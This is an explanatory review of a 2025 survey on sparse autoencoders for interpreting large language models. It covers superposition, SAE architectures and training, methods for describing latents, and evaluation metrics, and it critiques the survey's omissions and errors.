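# Shu et al.'s 2025 survey of sparse autoencoders for interpreting language models

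## What the survey covers and the problem it starts from

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* reviews one family of methods for finding out what happens inside a large language model. Dong Shu wrote it with Xuansheng Wu, Haiyan Zhao, Daking Rai, Ziyu Yao, Ninghao Liu and Mengnan Du. The seven work at Northwestern University, the University of Georgia, the New Jersey Institute of Technology and George Mason University. They posted a first version on 7 March 2025 and a revision in June, then published the final version that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to one of the main conferences on language processing.

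A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns to rebuild each of a language model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. An activation is the vector that the model computes for a token (a word or a piece of one) at a given layer. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent will represent one feature, a property of the text that a person could recognise and name.

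SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by reverse-engineering its internal computations. Earlier surveys covered the whole field. Shu and colleagues contrast their survey with one of these, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), in which Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves assess how the field could help control and align AI systems, consider the risk that it speeds up AI capabilities, and call for extending it to vision and reinforcement learning. Shu and colleagues cover only SAEs on language models, which leaves them room to explain how researchers build and train an SAE, interpret its latents, evaluate it and use it. This narrower scope also means that they leave out some closely related methods.

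### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious way to study a network is one neuron at a time. A researcher collects the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and looks for what they have in common. This sometimes gives a clear answer, but often it doesn't. Shu and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Researchers call this response to unrelated inputs polysemanticity. It also occurs in image models. One neuron in a classic vision model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

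Polysemanticity makes it hard to interpret a neuron or test what it does. If a neuron responds to citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean text, a researcher who sees it strongly active still has to read the text to find out which of these is present. Switching the neuron off to see whether the model gets worse at Korean has a similar problem, because doing so may also disturb how the model handles citations. Even a complete list of neurons therefore doesn't identify the separate concepts the model represents.

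### Superposition, and what an SAE should do about it

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. If all features had to be at right angles to one another, a layer with *n* neurons could hold only *n* of them. But for any fixed tolerance, the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles can grow exponentially with *n*. A model can therefore store many more features if they are allowed to interfere with each other slightly.

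In a simple example of this tradeoff, a layer has two neurons and three features, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. A points along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, we multiply the activation by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and add the results.

- With only A present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). The readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. Set negative readings to zero and the answer is exactly right.
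- With A and B both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). The readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which picks out the right two features at half their true strength.
- With all three present, the activation is (0, 0), and there is nothing left to read.

Packing features this way works as long as few are active at once. Language plausibly meets that condition, since very few tokens involve Korean, citations and web requests together. The toy layer also has polysemantic neurons, though nobody designed them. The first neuron's value changes when A, B or C appears, because the features do not line up with the neurons.

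An SAE is meant to recover the three arrows from the two axes. It has more latents than the activation has entries, and training pushes most of them to zero for any given token. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, uses the same reasoning to recover a long signal from fewer measurements, provided that most of the signal is zero. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had also considered preventing superposition more directly by training language models with sparse activations. They found counterexamples that persuaded them this would not prevent polysemanticity, so the remaining option was to decompose models after training.

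All of this rests on assumptions about how models represent features, and some are better supported than others. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, separates two claims. The weak claim is that models represent some or many features as directions in activation space, and according to the essay, considerable evidence now supports it. The strong claim, that models represent all or nearly all features this way, is much more speculative, and finding many directions does little to confirm it. In practice, much SAE research goes further and assumes that each dictionary entry will turn out to be something simple.

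Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that an SAE is biased towards concepts whose geometry fits the assumptions in its design. It may miss a concept that has some other shape in activation space, so a concept's absence from the dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

In their abstract, Shu and colleagues credit SAEs with an ability to disentangle superimposed features, but later measurements support this only in part. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs with the representations of the underlying model, which earlier work had mostly not done. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with SAEs of several widths and sparsity levels and five datasets, and measured what fraction of the strongly responding units responded to more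 than one concept. This fraction was lower for SAEs than for the model's own neurons, but some polysemanticity remained. SAEs also allowed more precise control over single concepts when the researchers partially suppressed units.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that each SAE feature corresponded to at most one concept, as one would hope, but each concept was spread over many features. When the experimenters steered the model by changing individual features, a single feature generally affected many concepts, even when the SAE had been trained on data in which the concepts were uniformly distributed. A feature can therefore be selective when used to detect a concept but not when used to change the model's behaviour. The survey's abstract uses "disentangle" to cover both kinds of selectivity without distinguishing them.

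### From single neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Shu and colleagues divide the history into three stages. From 2022 into 2023, researchers mostly tried to interpret single neurons and ran into polysemanticity. In late 2023 they began using SAEs on small models. In 2024 they applied SAEs to models of the size people use: Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

The outline is sound. The third stage differed from the second mainly in scale. Anthropic trained three SAEs on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized production model, and used scaling laws (measured trends in how results improve with computing power) to choose their design. Zhengfu He and colleagues extracted millions of features from the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Optimism was high in mid-2024. *A gentle introduction to sparse autoencoders*, a post for technical readers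 from outside the field, presented SAEs as the first repeatable and scalable way to look inside virtually any language model built on the transformer, the standard architecture.

The survey's history appears to attribute the 2023 paper by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues to Anthropic, but they were not at Anthropic. According to *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a retrospective essay, two separate teams introduced SAEs for language models that year. Trenton Bricken and colleagues were the team at Anthropic, and the essay places Cunningham and colleagues at Conjecture, another AI company. The distinction matters a little because two groups reaching the same method separately is better evidence for it than one group publishing twice.

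The other slips are smaller. In the history, Shu and colleagues call the features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet "neurons", which blurs the distinction between neurons and features that led researchers to SAEs. They cite Samuel Marks by first name, as "Samuel et al." They also print the date 05/23 twice in their timeline, and one of these evidently belongs to the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, which came out in late May 2024.

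A history of SAEs that ends in 2024 also stops near their high point. The same retrospective essay describes a group led by Lee Sharkey that gave up on SAEs because it came to doubt the theory of concepts behind them. The group now decomposes a model's weights, the fixed numbers that determine what it computes, rather than the resulting activations, which SAEs decompose. A fourth stage of the history would have to include departures like this one as well as the larger dictionaries.

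### Older work under other names

Most of the ideas behind SAEs predate 2023. Sparse coding describes each input as a combination of a few elements from a larger set, and dictionary learning learns that set from data. An SAE does both. Superposition builds on the older idea of distributed representations, in which a network stores a concept as a pattern across many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. Researchers on disentanglement had also long tried to get networks to represent separate factors of variation, such as an object's shape and colour, in separate coordinates.

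Shu and colleagues, citing *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, say that mechanistic interpretability researchers neglect these literatures. According to the survey, these researchers therefore rediscover existing techniques and overlook baselines, the simpler methods that a new method should be tested against.

The first complaint is fair, and it also applies to the survey. Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the activations of transformer language models in 2021, two years before the papers that open the survey's second stage. The June text's reference list omits their work. A reader who relied on the survey's history would conclude that dictionary learning was first applied to language models in 2023.

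The complaint about baselines matters more in practice, because without baselines nobody can tell whether a result needed an SAE, whereas wasted effort mainly affects the researchers who waste it. The obvious baseline is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a concept in the activations. Shu and colleagues covered that comparison in an appendix in June. By October 2026, a second, openly critical survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), included the usefulness of SAEs among its headings.

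### What changed between versions, and what is missing

Between March and June 2025, Shu and colleagues added the probe appendix and a table of evaluation results. They also moved the history, the catalogue of SAE variants and the discussion of research challenges from the main text to appendices. Conference length limits may well explain the move, but someone who reads only the main text of the June version gets the method and its uses without the fuller account of its problems.

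The abstract's wording also changed, from calling SAEs a "particularly promising" method in March to "promising" in June and November. This is at most a small retreat, since the introduction of the June text keeps "particularly promising". The March abstract also ended with a concession that challenges remained in implementing and scaling SAEs. The November abstract replaces that sentence with a list of four contributions: the technical framework, the ways of explaining features, the ways of evaluating SAEs, and the applications.

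The most consequential gap in the June text is in its coverage of computation, meaning how the features at one layer produce those at the next. An SAE doesn't show this, because it only lists the features in one activation at one point in the model. The reference list omits three lines of work that address the question.

Transcoders are the closest to SAEs. An SAE learns to reconstruct an activation from itself through a small number of active latents. A transcoder also uses a small number of active latents, but learns to predict a model component's output from its input, so researchers can trace which input features lead to which output features. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary hosted at Stanford, treats both as forms of sparse coding, so a survey of one would naturally include at least a paragraph on the other.

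The sparse feature circuits method starts with SAE latents and estimates how much each one causally contributes to later latents and to the model's answer. It produces a graph of features that together carry out a task. This work was available well before the survey. Chowdhury and Ragata (2024) credit the sparse feature circuits paper to Marks in *SAEs*, a set of class notes from October 2024. Shu and colleagues cite the same researcher by first name.

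Anthropic's circuit tracing method uses transcoders to build similar graphs, each for a single prompt. It was published in late March 2025, about three weeks after the first version of the survey, so that version could not have included it, but there was time to add it by June.

The survey covers only SAEs, which is a reasonable boundary. But its subtitle is *Interpreting the Internal Mechanisms of Large Language Models*, and a mechanism consists of parts and their interactions. The June text covers the parts at length, but readers have to go to the work it omits to learn how they interact.

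## How a sparse autoencoder is built and trained

An SAE breaks a model's activations into features using two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear step between them. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* defines the basic design with three equations, one each for the encoder, the decoder and the training loss.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The input is an activation z, written as a row of *d* numbers. The encoder turns it into *m* latent activations, where *m* is much larger than *d*:

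h(z) = ReLU(zW_enc + b_enc)

W_enc is a grid of learned weights with one column per latent. Multiplying z by a column gives a number, which is large when z points in the same direction as the column. The bias b_enc shifts each number up or down. ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones unchanged.

The decoder rebuilds the activation:

ẑ = h(z)W_dec + b_dec

Each row of W_dec is one latent's direction in activation space. The rebuilt vector ẑ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a fixed offset b_dec.

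Training adjusts all the weights and biases to lower this loss:

L(z) = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h(z)‖₁

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between z and ẑ. The second is α, a number the researcher chooses, times the L1 norm of h(z), which here is the sum of the latent activations. A higher α leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse.

The risk of training an SAE without the sparsity term is that it would copy its input. With one latent for the positive values of each entry of z and another for the negative values, 2*d* latents can rebuild any activation perfectly without separating it into features. Shu and colleagues describe the risk as memorising the training data, but this copying would also work on activations that never appeared in training.

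The formula also needs a constraint on the length of each direction, which it doesn't include. Without one, doubling a direction's length and halving its latent's activation would halve the penalty on that latent without changing ẑ. Lamsiyah and colleagues mention fixing every direction at length 1 as one remedy. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) rescaled the directions to that length after every update when training *Gemma Scope*, a collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models.

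To get training data for a sparse autoencoder, researchers run a trained language model over a large body of text and record its activations. Nobody labels the text, and the language model doesn't change. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled the recorded activations and trained the autoencoder on 4,096 at a time.

### A worked example

Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three latents, P, Q and R, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and all biases are zero. The activation is (1.2, 1.6), which is twice R's direction.

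The encoder computes 1.2 for P, 1.6 for Q and 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.0 for R. All three are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The decoder adds 1.2 × (1, 0), 1.6 × (0, 1) and 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets (2.4, 3.2), twice the input of (1.2, 1.6). P and Q fire only because their directions overlap with R's. If only R were active, the decoder would reproduce the input with zero error.

P and Q without R would also rebuild the activation exactly, so the squared error is zero for both explanations. The L1 norm is 2.8 for P and Q together and 2.0 for R, so the penalty favours the explanation that uses one latent.

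But the penalty also makes R's activation too low. If R is the only active latent and its activation is *a*, the squared error is (2 − *a*)². With α = 0.4, the loss is (2 − *a*)² + 0.4*a*, which is lowest at *a* = 1.8. The loss there is 0.76, compared with 0.80 at the correct value of 2.0. This effect is called shrinkage. In this example it equals α/2, so raising α to remove more spurious latents also makes the remaining ones less accurate.

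Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tested for shrinkage in SAEs trained on real activations. They held the decoder and the set of active latents fixed, then searched for the activation strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, these strengths were higher on average than the ones the encoder had computed, as expected if the penalty had pulled them down.

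### Designs that avoid shrinkage

Most architectures in the survey's taxonomy determine which latents are active separately from how strongly they activate, whereas ReLU and L1 tie the two together. In the table below, *a* stands for zW_enc + b_enc, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ‖h‖₀ is the number of active latents. The step function is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise.

| Design | Latent activations h(z) | Sparsity term in the loss |
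|---|---|---|
| Basic | ReLU(*a*) | α‖h‖₁ |
| Gated | step(*a*_gate) ⊙ ReLU(*a*_mag) | α‖ReLU(*a*_gate)‖₁ |
| TopK | the *k* largest entries of *a*, with the rest set to zero | none |
| BatchTopK | the *B* × *k* largest entries across a batch of *B* activations, with the rest set to zero | none |
| JumpReLU | each entry of *a* that exceeds its latent's threshold θ, with the rest set to zero | α‖h‖₀ |

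For each latent, a Gated SAE computes a gate, which determines whether the latent is active, and a magnitude, which determines how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. In the example, the penalty could pull R's gate from 2.0 down to 1.8, but the magnitude would stay at 2.0 because the gate would still be positive. An extra reconstruction term in the loss keeps the gates informative.

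*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives another reason for the split. A feature's readings may cluster around 2 when it is present and scatter around 0 when it is absent, because other features interfere. A ReLU encoder can remove this noise with a negative bias, but the bias also lowers the readings when the feature is present. In the worked example, a bias of −1.7 and a threshold of 1.7 both set P and Q to zero, but the bias reduces R to 0.3 while the threshold leaves it at 2.0. Once trained, a Gated SAE is equivalent to an SAE with thresholds of this kind.

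TopK drops the penalty. The researcher chooses *k*, and the SAE keeps only the *k* largest latents for each token. With *k* = 1, the example comes out exactly right. When Gao and colleagues repeated their shrinkage test on TopK SAEs, the best strengths were no longer systematically higher than the SAE's own. But correcting the strengths in the ReLU SAEs closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two designs, so shrinkage can't have been the L1 penalty's only fault.

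TopK gives every token the same number of latents, so a comma gets as many as a word full of meaning, a weakness Gao and colleagues acknowledge. BatchTopK sets the limit for a whole batch instead, so a complicated token can use more than *k* latents and a simple one fewer. Outside training, a token's result shouldn't depend on which other tokens are in its batch, so the SAE switches to a fixed threshold estimated from the training data.

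JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and directly penalises the number of active latents. A tiny change in a threshold almost never changes that number, so the ordinary gradient is zero and doesn't show how to adjust the threshold. Training instead uses an approximate gradient, calculated from the readings close to the threshold. Lieberum and colleagues found that using readings from too wide a range biased the estimate and worsened the reconstruction, while too narrow a range made the estimate so noisy that the thresholds didn't train at all.

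None of these designs is clearly best. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI compared TopK with ReLU, Gated and ProLU SAEs and found TopK best overall, though Gated came close. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose JumpReLU because it had done slightly better in earlier results. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but that it had mixed results against JumpReLU on Gemma-2-2B in how well the language model still predicted text. The survey lists ProLU and JumpReLU as separate architectures, whereas Gao and colleagues treat them as two names for the same activation function.

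### Other changes to the design and the training

The remaining architecture in the taxonomy, the Switch SAE, divides the dictionary among several smaller SAEs, and a router sends each activation to just one of them. A wide dictionary then takes much less computation to run, although two of the smaller SAEs may learn the same common feature.

Shu and colleagues group a second set of methods under training strategy. End-to-end training replaces the squared error with a measure of how much the language model's predictions change when ẑ takes the place of z. The idea is that an error matters only if later layers are sensitive to it. Layer-group training fits one SAE to several neighbouring layers so that fewer SAEs are needed. Specialized SAEs train on text from one field, so that concepts too rare to get a latent in a general dictionary appear often enough to be learned.

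The survey doesn't always separate architecture from training strategy convincingly. It puts BatchTopK under architecture and Mutual Choice under training, though both share a budget of active latents across tokens. It also puts SAEs for models of formal languages under training, which Lamsiyah and colleagues more sensibly describe as a testbed.

In nearly all of these designs, many latents stop firing during training and never recover. Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, and only 12 million still fired at the end of training. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without precautions. They found it effective to start the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and to add a loss term that trains dead latents on whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. With both precautions, only 7% of the latents died in a 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4.

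The taxonomy in the survey's June 2025 text omits two newer ideas. One is the Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, which puts its latents in a fixed order and reconstructs the activation several times, each time using a longer stretch from the start of the list. In one set-up in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the stretches are the first 4,096 latents, the first 16,384 and the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors from all the reconstructions. Because the shortest stretch has to reconstruct activations from every kind of text, the first latents tend to learn general features and later ones tend to learn specific features.

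Matryoshka SAEs are meant to reduce absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one that should also have fired. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, credit them with notable progress but still found absorption in them. They reduced it further in most of their tests by replacing 30% of the words in the training text with an ellipsis, which breaks up words that usually occur together.

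Temporal SAEs use the order of the tokens, which ordinary training discards by shuffling them. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two versions. One encourages latents to change slowly from token to token, to try to capture features such as the topic of a passage. The other separates what the preceding text makes predictable from what is new. They warn that a slowly changing latent may not be meaningful, since a frequently repeated word also produces a stable signal.

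### What training costs

Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens to train their SAEs with 16,400 latents, 8 billion for the intermediate sizes, and 16 billion for those with about a million latents. With 131,000 latents, a batch of 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day.

Training a single SAE takes far less compute than training the language model itself, although Shu and colleagues state that training SAEs takes more. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Gemma-2-2B has 2.6 billion weights and Google trained it on about 2 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²² operations. An SAE with 131,000 latents for that model has about 600 million weights, so training it on 8 billion tokens takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, a thousandth as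 many. The million-latent SAE has more weights than the language model, but it trains on so much less text that it needs only about 1.5% as much compute.

The claim is a little closer to true for a complete collection of SAEs. The main release of Gemma Scope contains more than 400, or over 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels. Lieberum and colleagues put the total compute at over 20% of that used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. That is around 6 × 10²² operations, about twice the estimate for Gemma-2-2B. But the collection also covers the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which by the same rule took about 4 × 10²³ operations to train, and parts of a still larger model, so the SAEs together took much less compute than the models they were trained on.

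The project also saved about 20 pebibytes (over 20 million gigabytes) of activations to disk, because regenerating them for each new SAE would have cost more. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to train an SAE for GPT-4 grows roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. Doubling the dictionary also doubles the compute per token, so total compute about triples. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

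### What the reconstruction leaves out

Shu and colleagues list reconstruction error as one limit of SAEs. They cite a finding that putting an SAE into GPT-4 degrades it to the level expected of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues report this result for an SAE with 16 million latents. They replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model then predicted text.

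Predictions improve slowly as compute grows, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute has more than a tenth of the ability. The loss is still large for a single layer. On an older measure, which scores a model with that layer's activations set to zero as 0%, the same SAE preserves 98.2% of performance. But zeroing the activations damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well, so Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with compute.

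How much an SAE's errors hurt the model's predictions depends on where the SAE is placed. Lieberum and colleagues measured this effect in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and in the outputs of individual components. The SAEs missed a roughly similar share of the activations in each place, but errors in the residual stream hurt predictions more, probably because all communication between earlier and later layers passes through it.

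Bigger dictionaries may not eliminate reconstruction error. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 results includes an error that remains however many latents the SAE has. With 32 active latents, this error is about a fifth of the variation in the activations. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary could compress. If some of the error is structure, explaining GPT-4's behaviour in terms of latents could miss something important.

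### Whether training finds the right features

Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that the latents are the model's features. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of a dictionary so large that every possible activation has its own latent. Only one latent would be active at a time and the reconstruction error would be zero, but the dictionary would explain nothing. Shu and colleagues also list weak theoretical foundations as a limit of SAEs, and later work has made this concern more specific.

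SAEs assume that each feature is a single direction, which may not always hold. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work by Josh Engels and others on concepts that need two or more dimensions. The best-known example is the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. An SAE can represent a circle with a few latents that span its plane, or with many latents that each cover a short arc. A latent for the arc around Monday would look like an ordinary Monday feature, so a researcher examining latents one at a time could not tell that the days form a circle.

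Training can also fail when every feature is a single direction. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact solution for an idealised SAE and finds that the SAE generally doesn't recover all the true features unless they are extremely sparse. According to the researchers' conference slides, some features shrink and others vanish. They propose reweighting the reconstruction loss to reduce both problems. The analysis assumes that the encoder and decoder share weights, so it may not fully apply to the SAEs that people use.

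Researchers can check feature recovery directly on artificial data, because they create the features themselves. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) count a feature as recovered if at least one latent points in nearly the same direction. The test that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe used a cutoff of 0.9 cosine similarity, which allows an angle of about 26 degrees. It had 128 features, and the number present varied between inputs. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features with K = 20, but only 23.4% with K = 50.

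Chen and colleagues explain feature recovery by how often latents fire. In their experiments, a latent reliably learned a feature when it fired about as often as the feature occurred, though the match could be looser when there was less superposition. TopK fixes the number of latents per token but gives no direct control over how often each one fires. Their alternative, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the latents into groups with target frequencies from 10% of inputs down to 0.01%, and adjusts the biases to keep each group near its target. On two small language models, it reconstructed activations about as well as TopK and gave more consistent features from run to run. But it is sensitive to the choice of target frequencies. In the artificial test, it recovered every feature when the targets covered the right frequencies, and 3.9% when they didn't.

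*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports the same pattern for TopK on different artificial data. With *k* = 4, the TopK SAE recovered all 22 of the features that the underlying model represented well, while an SAE with an L1 penalty at similar sparsity recovered 77%. With *k* = 13, the TopK SAE recovered only 11%. Its reconstruction error was about 34 times lower than with *k* = 4, so choosing among these SAEs by reconstruction error would have selected the one that recovered the fewest features.

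The true features of a real language model are unknown, so researchers can't look up the right *k*. They can check whether two training runs with different random starting points find the same latents. Chen and colleagues regard TopK as unreliable on this test. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) is more optimistic. It reports that, with suitable training choices, TopK runs on language-model activations reached an average similarity of about 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. On artificial data, with a dictionary of exactly the right size, the average similarity was 0.97. Agreement between runs rules out some accidents of training, but two runs with the same badly chosen *k* could still find the same wrong features.

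## How features are explained and dictionaries are scored

Training an SAE produces thousands or millions of unlabeled latents. To find out what a latent represents, researchers can look at the text that activates it or at the words it makes the language model more likely to produce. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* calls these input-based and output-based explanations and illustrates them with a latent related to food.

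### Four ways to describe a latent

The standard input-based method is MaxAct. Researchers collect the passages that activate a latent most strongly, and a person or another language model summarises them. For a food latent, the passages might be recipes and restaurant reviews. Researchers had previously tried the same procedure on single neurons.

Much of a passage may have nothing to do with the latent, so a pruned version of MaxAct deletes words as long as the latent keeps at least half its original activation. Suppose the latent reaches 8 on "we sat by the window and ordered a bowl of soup" and 5 on "a bowl of soup". The shorter phrase meets the threshold, because 5 is more than half of 8, and it shows more clearly what the latent responds to.

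VocabProj is an output-based method that needs no text. It multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the matrix the language model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The latent most directly promotes the words with the highest scores.

Some words score highly for almost every latent, so they reveal little about any particular latent. MutInfo (mutual information) favours words that help identify which latent is active. If the food latent gives "the" a score of 5 and "soup" a score of 4, while most other latents give "the" about 5 and "soup" about 0, VocabProj would rank "the" first for the food latent and MutInfo would rank "soup" first.

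Input-based and output-based descriptions of a latent can disagree without either being wrong. MaxAct depends on the latent's encoder weights, while VocabProj depends on its decoder direction, and training doesn't force the two to match. For example, if a latent fires on "the waiter brought us" and promotes "soup" and "bread", its MaxAct description would be about restaurants and its VocabProj description would be about food.

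The balance between the two roles can shift with depth. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, checked whether the tokens most closely aligned with each latent's encoder or decoder formed a coherent group. In Llama-3.1-8B, coherent encoder groups were very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. Coherent decoder groups were nearly absent in the early layers, but over half the latents in the last layer had one. An output-based description of an early Llama latent is therefore likely to be uninformative. In Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, both kinds of group were most common near the first and last layers.

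To test whether these word lists predict a latent's effect, Liu and Deng switched off latents with coherent decoder lists and compared each with a latent of matched size that had no coherent list. Switching off the latent with the coherent list changed the listed word's score more in 88–100% of the pairs, depending on the model and layer. But only about a quarter of Gemma's latents had coherent lists, by cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose. Some of the rest may affect which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, which a word list wouldn't show.

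### Testing a description

Checking millions of descriptions by hand is impractical, so researchers usually have a language model do it, a method called automated interpretability. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages that strongly activated a latent and asked it for a short description. A second copy of the model read the description and predicted which of 100 new passages would activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions. Half of the passages activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5.

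A high score shows that the description fits the latent, but the same description may fit many others equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents, from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, that Samuel Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand. The latents had only 235 different labels. One label, "plural nouns", covered 101 latents, and 82% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. On average, knowing the label narrowed the choice from 722 latents to about seven.

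These figures probably overstate the problem for someone using a single SAE, because the latents come from two models and many layers, and a user normally knows which model and layer a latent belongs to. McCann also notes that the Gemma labels cluster in one conceptual area, and that some repetition may be real, because a model can represent the same concept at several layers. The count of 722 is also slightly unclear, since the corpus has 470 Gemma labels and 277 Pythia labels, and removing the one duplicate McCann mentions leaves 746.

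McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat even more often, but didn't test this. The proposed remedy is to compare each latent with similar ones, using passages that activate one but not the other. A description that fits both equally well would score about 0.5. McCann estimates that this takes about 32 times as many judgements as the usual test, and nobody has yet shown how much it would change the scores of real SAEs.

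### What the metrics measure

Shu and colleagues divide the metrics for a whole dictionary into structural ones, which cover reconstruction and sparsity, and functional ones, which cover interpretability and robustness. Robustness means whether the latents still work under new conditions. For example, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether SAEs trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 also worked on longer texts and on a fine-tuned version of the model.

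The main sparsity metric is L0, the average number of latents active per token. A common reconstruction metric is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average activation scores 0.

Explained variance is 1 minus the squared error divided by a measure of the activation's size or spread, and papers use different measures. Korznikov and colleagues divide by the variation around the average, whereas the formula in *Llama Scope* divides by the squared length of the activation. Suppose an activation has one entry, which is 10 for half the tokens and 12 for the rest, and an SAE always outputs 11. The first formula gives 0 because the SAE has learned only the average, while the second gives about 0.99.

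Feature absorption is harder to define, and the survey's main text and appendix describe it differently. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for SAEs, describes it as a side effect of sparsity when one concept implies another. For example, the token "short" starts with S. An SAE can represent it with two latents, one for the word and one for the initial letter, or with a single "short" latent that also encodes the initial letter. The second option is sparser, but the "starts with S" latent then doesn't activate on "short", even though its description suggests it should. A researcher who relied on that latent to find words starting with S would miss some of them.

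The survey also wrongly presents RAVEL as a test in which a language model writes and assesses descriptions of features, which is how automated interpretability works. The original *RAVEL* (2024), by Jing Huang and colleagues, tests whether an interpretability method can isolate one attribute of an entity inside a model and change it. In the SAEBench version, researchers copy selected latent activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target attribute and success at leaving the others unchanged.

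### The survey's evaluation table

The table that Shu and colleagues added in June 2025 is most useful for its five Gemma Scope SAEs, which differ in sparsity. As L0 rises from 22 to 472, explained variance rises from 0.824 to 0.941, so activating about 21 times as many latents cuts the unexplained variance by about two-thirds.

Mean absorption ranks the SAEs differently, so which one looks best depends on the metric. It is lowest, at 0.055, for the SAE with an L0 of about 175, and higher for the densest one. If pressure for sparsity were the only cause of absorption, the densest SAE should have the least. But the table has only one SAE at each sparsity level, so the reversal may be noise.

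The SAEs perform almost equally well on probing. Linear probes trained on their latents score between 0.952 and 0.958, and a probe on the model's own activations scores 0.958. According to the survey's text, the densest SAE exceeds this baseline, but they tie in the table.

The scores are also surprisingly high for *sparse* probing, which normally allows the probe only a few latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested a Gemma Scope SAE from the same layer and got 0.722 with one latent and 0.852 with five. The survey's probes may therefore have used all the latents. If so, the row shows that the SAEs preserve the information needed to detect a concept, but not that any single latent represents it.

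A more serious problem is that the Llama Scope column lists an L0 of 869. He et al. chose the number of active latents, K, before training. Afterwards they replaced the TopK rule with a threshold set so that K latents would still fire on average, so an L0 of 869 would require a K of about 869. Karvonen et al. recommend comparing SAEs with an L0 of 20 to 200, the range in which earlier work found the most interpretable latents.

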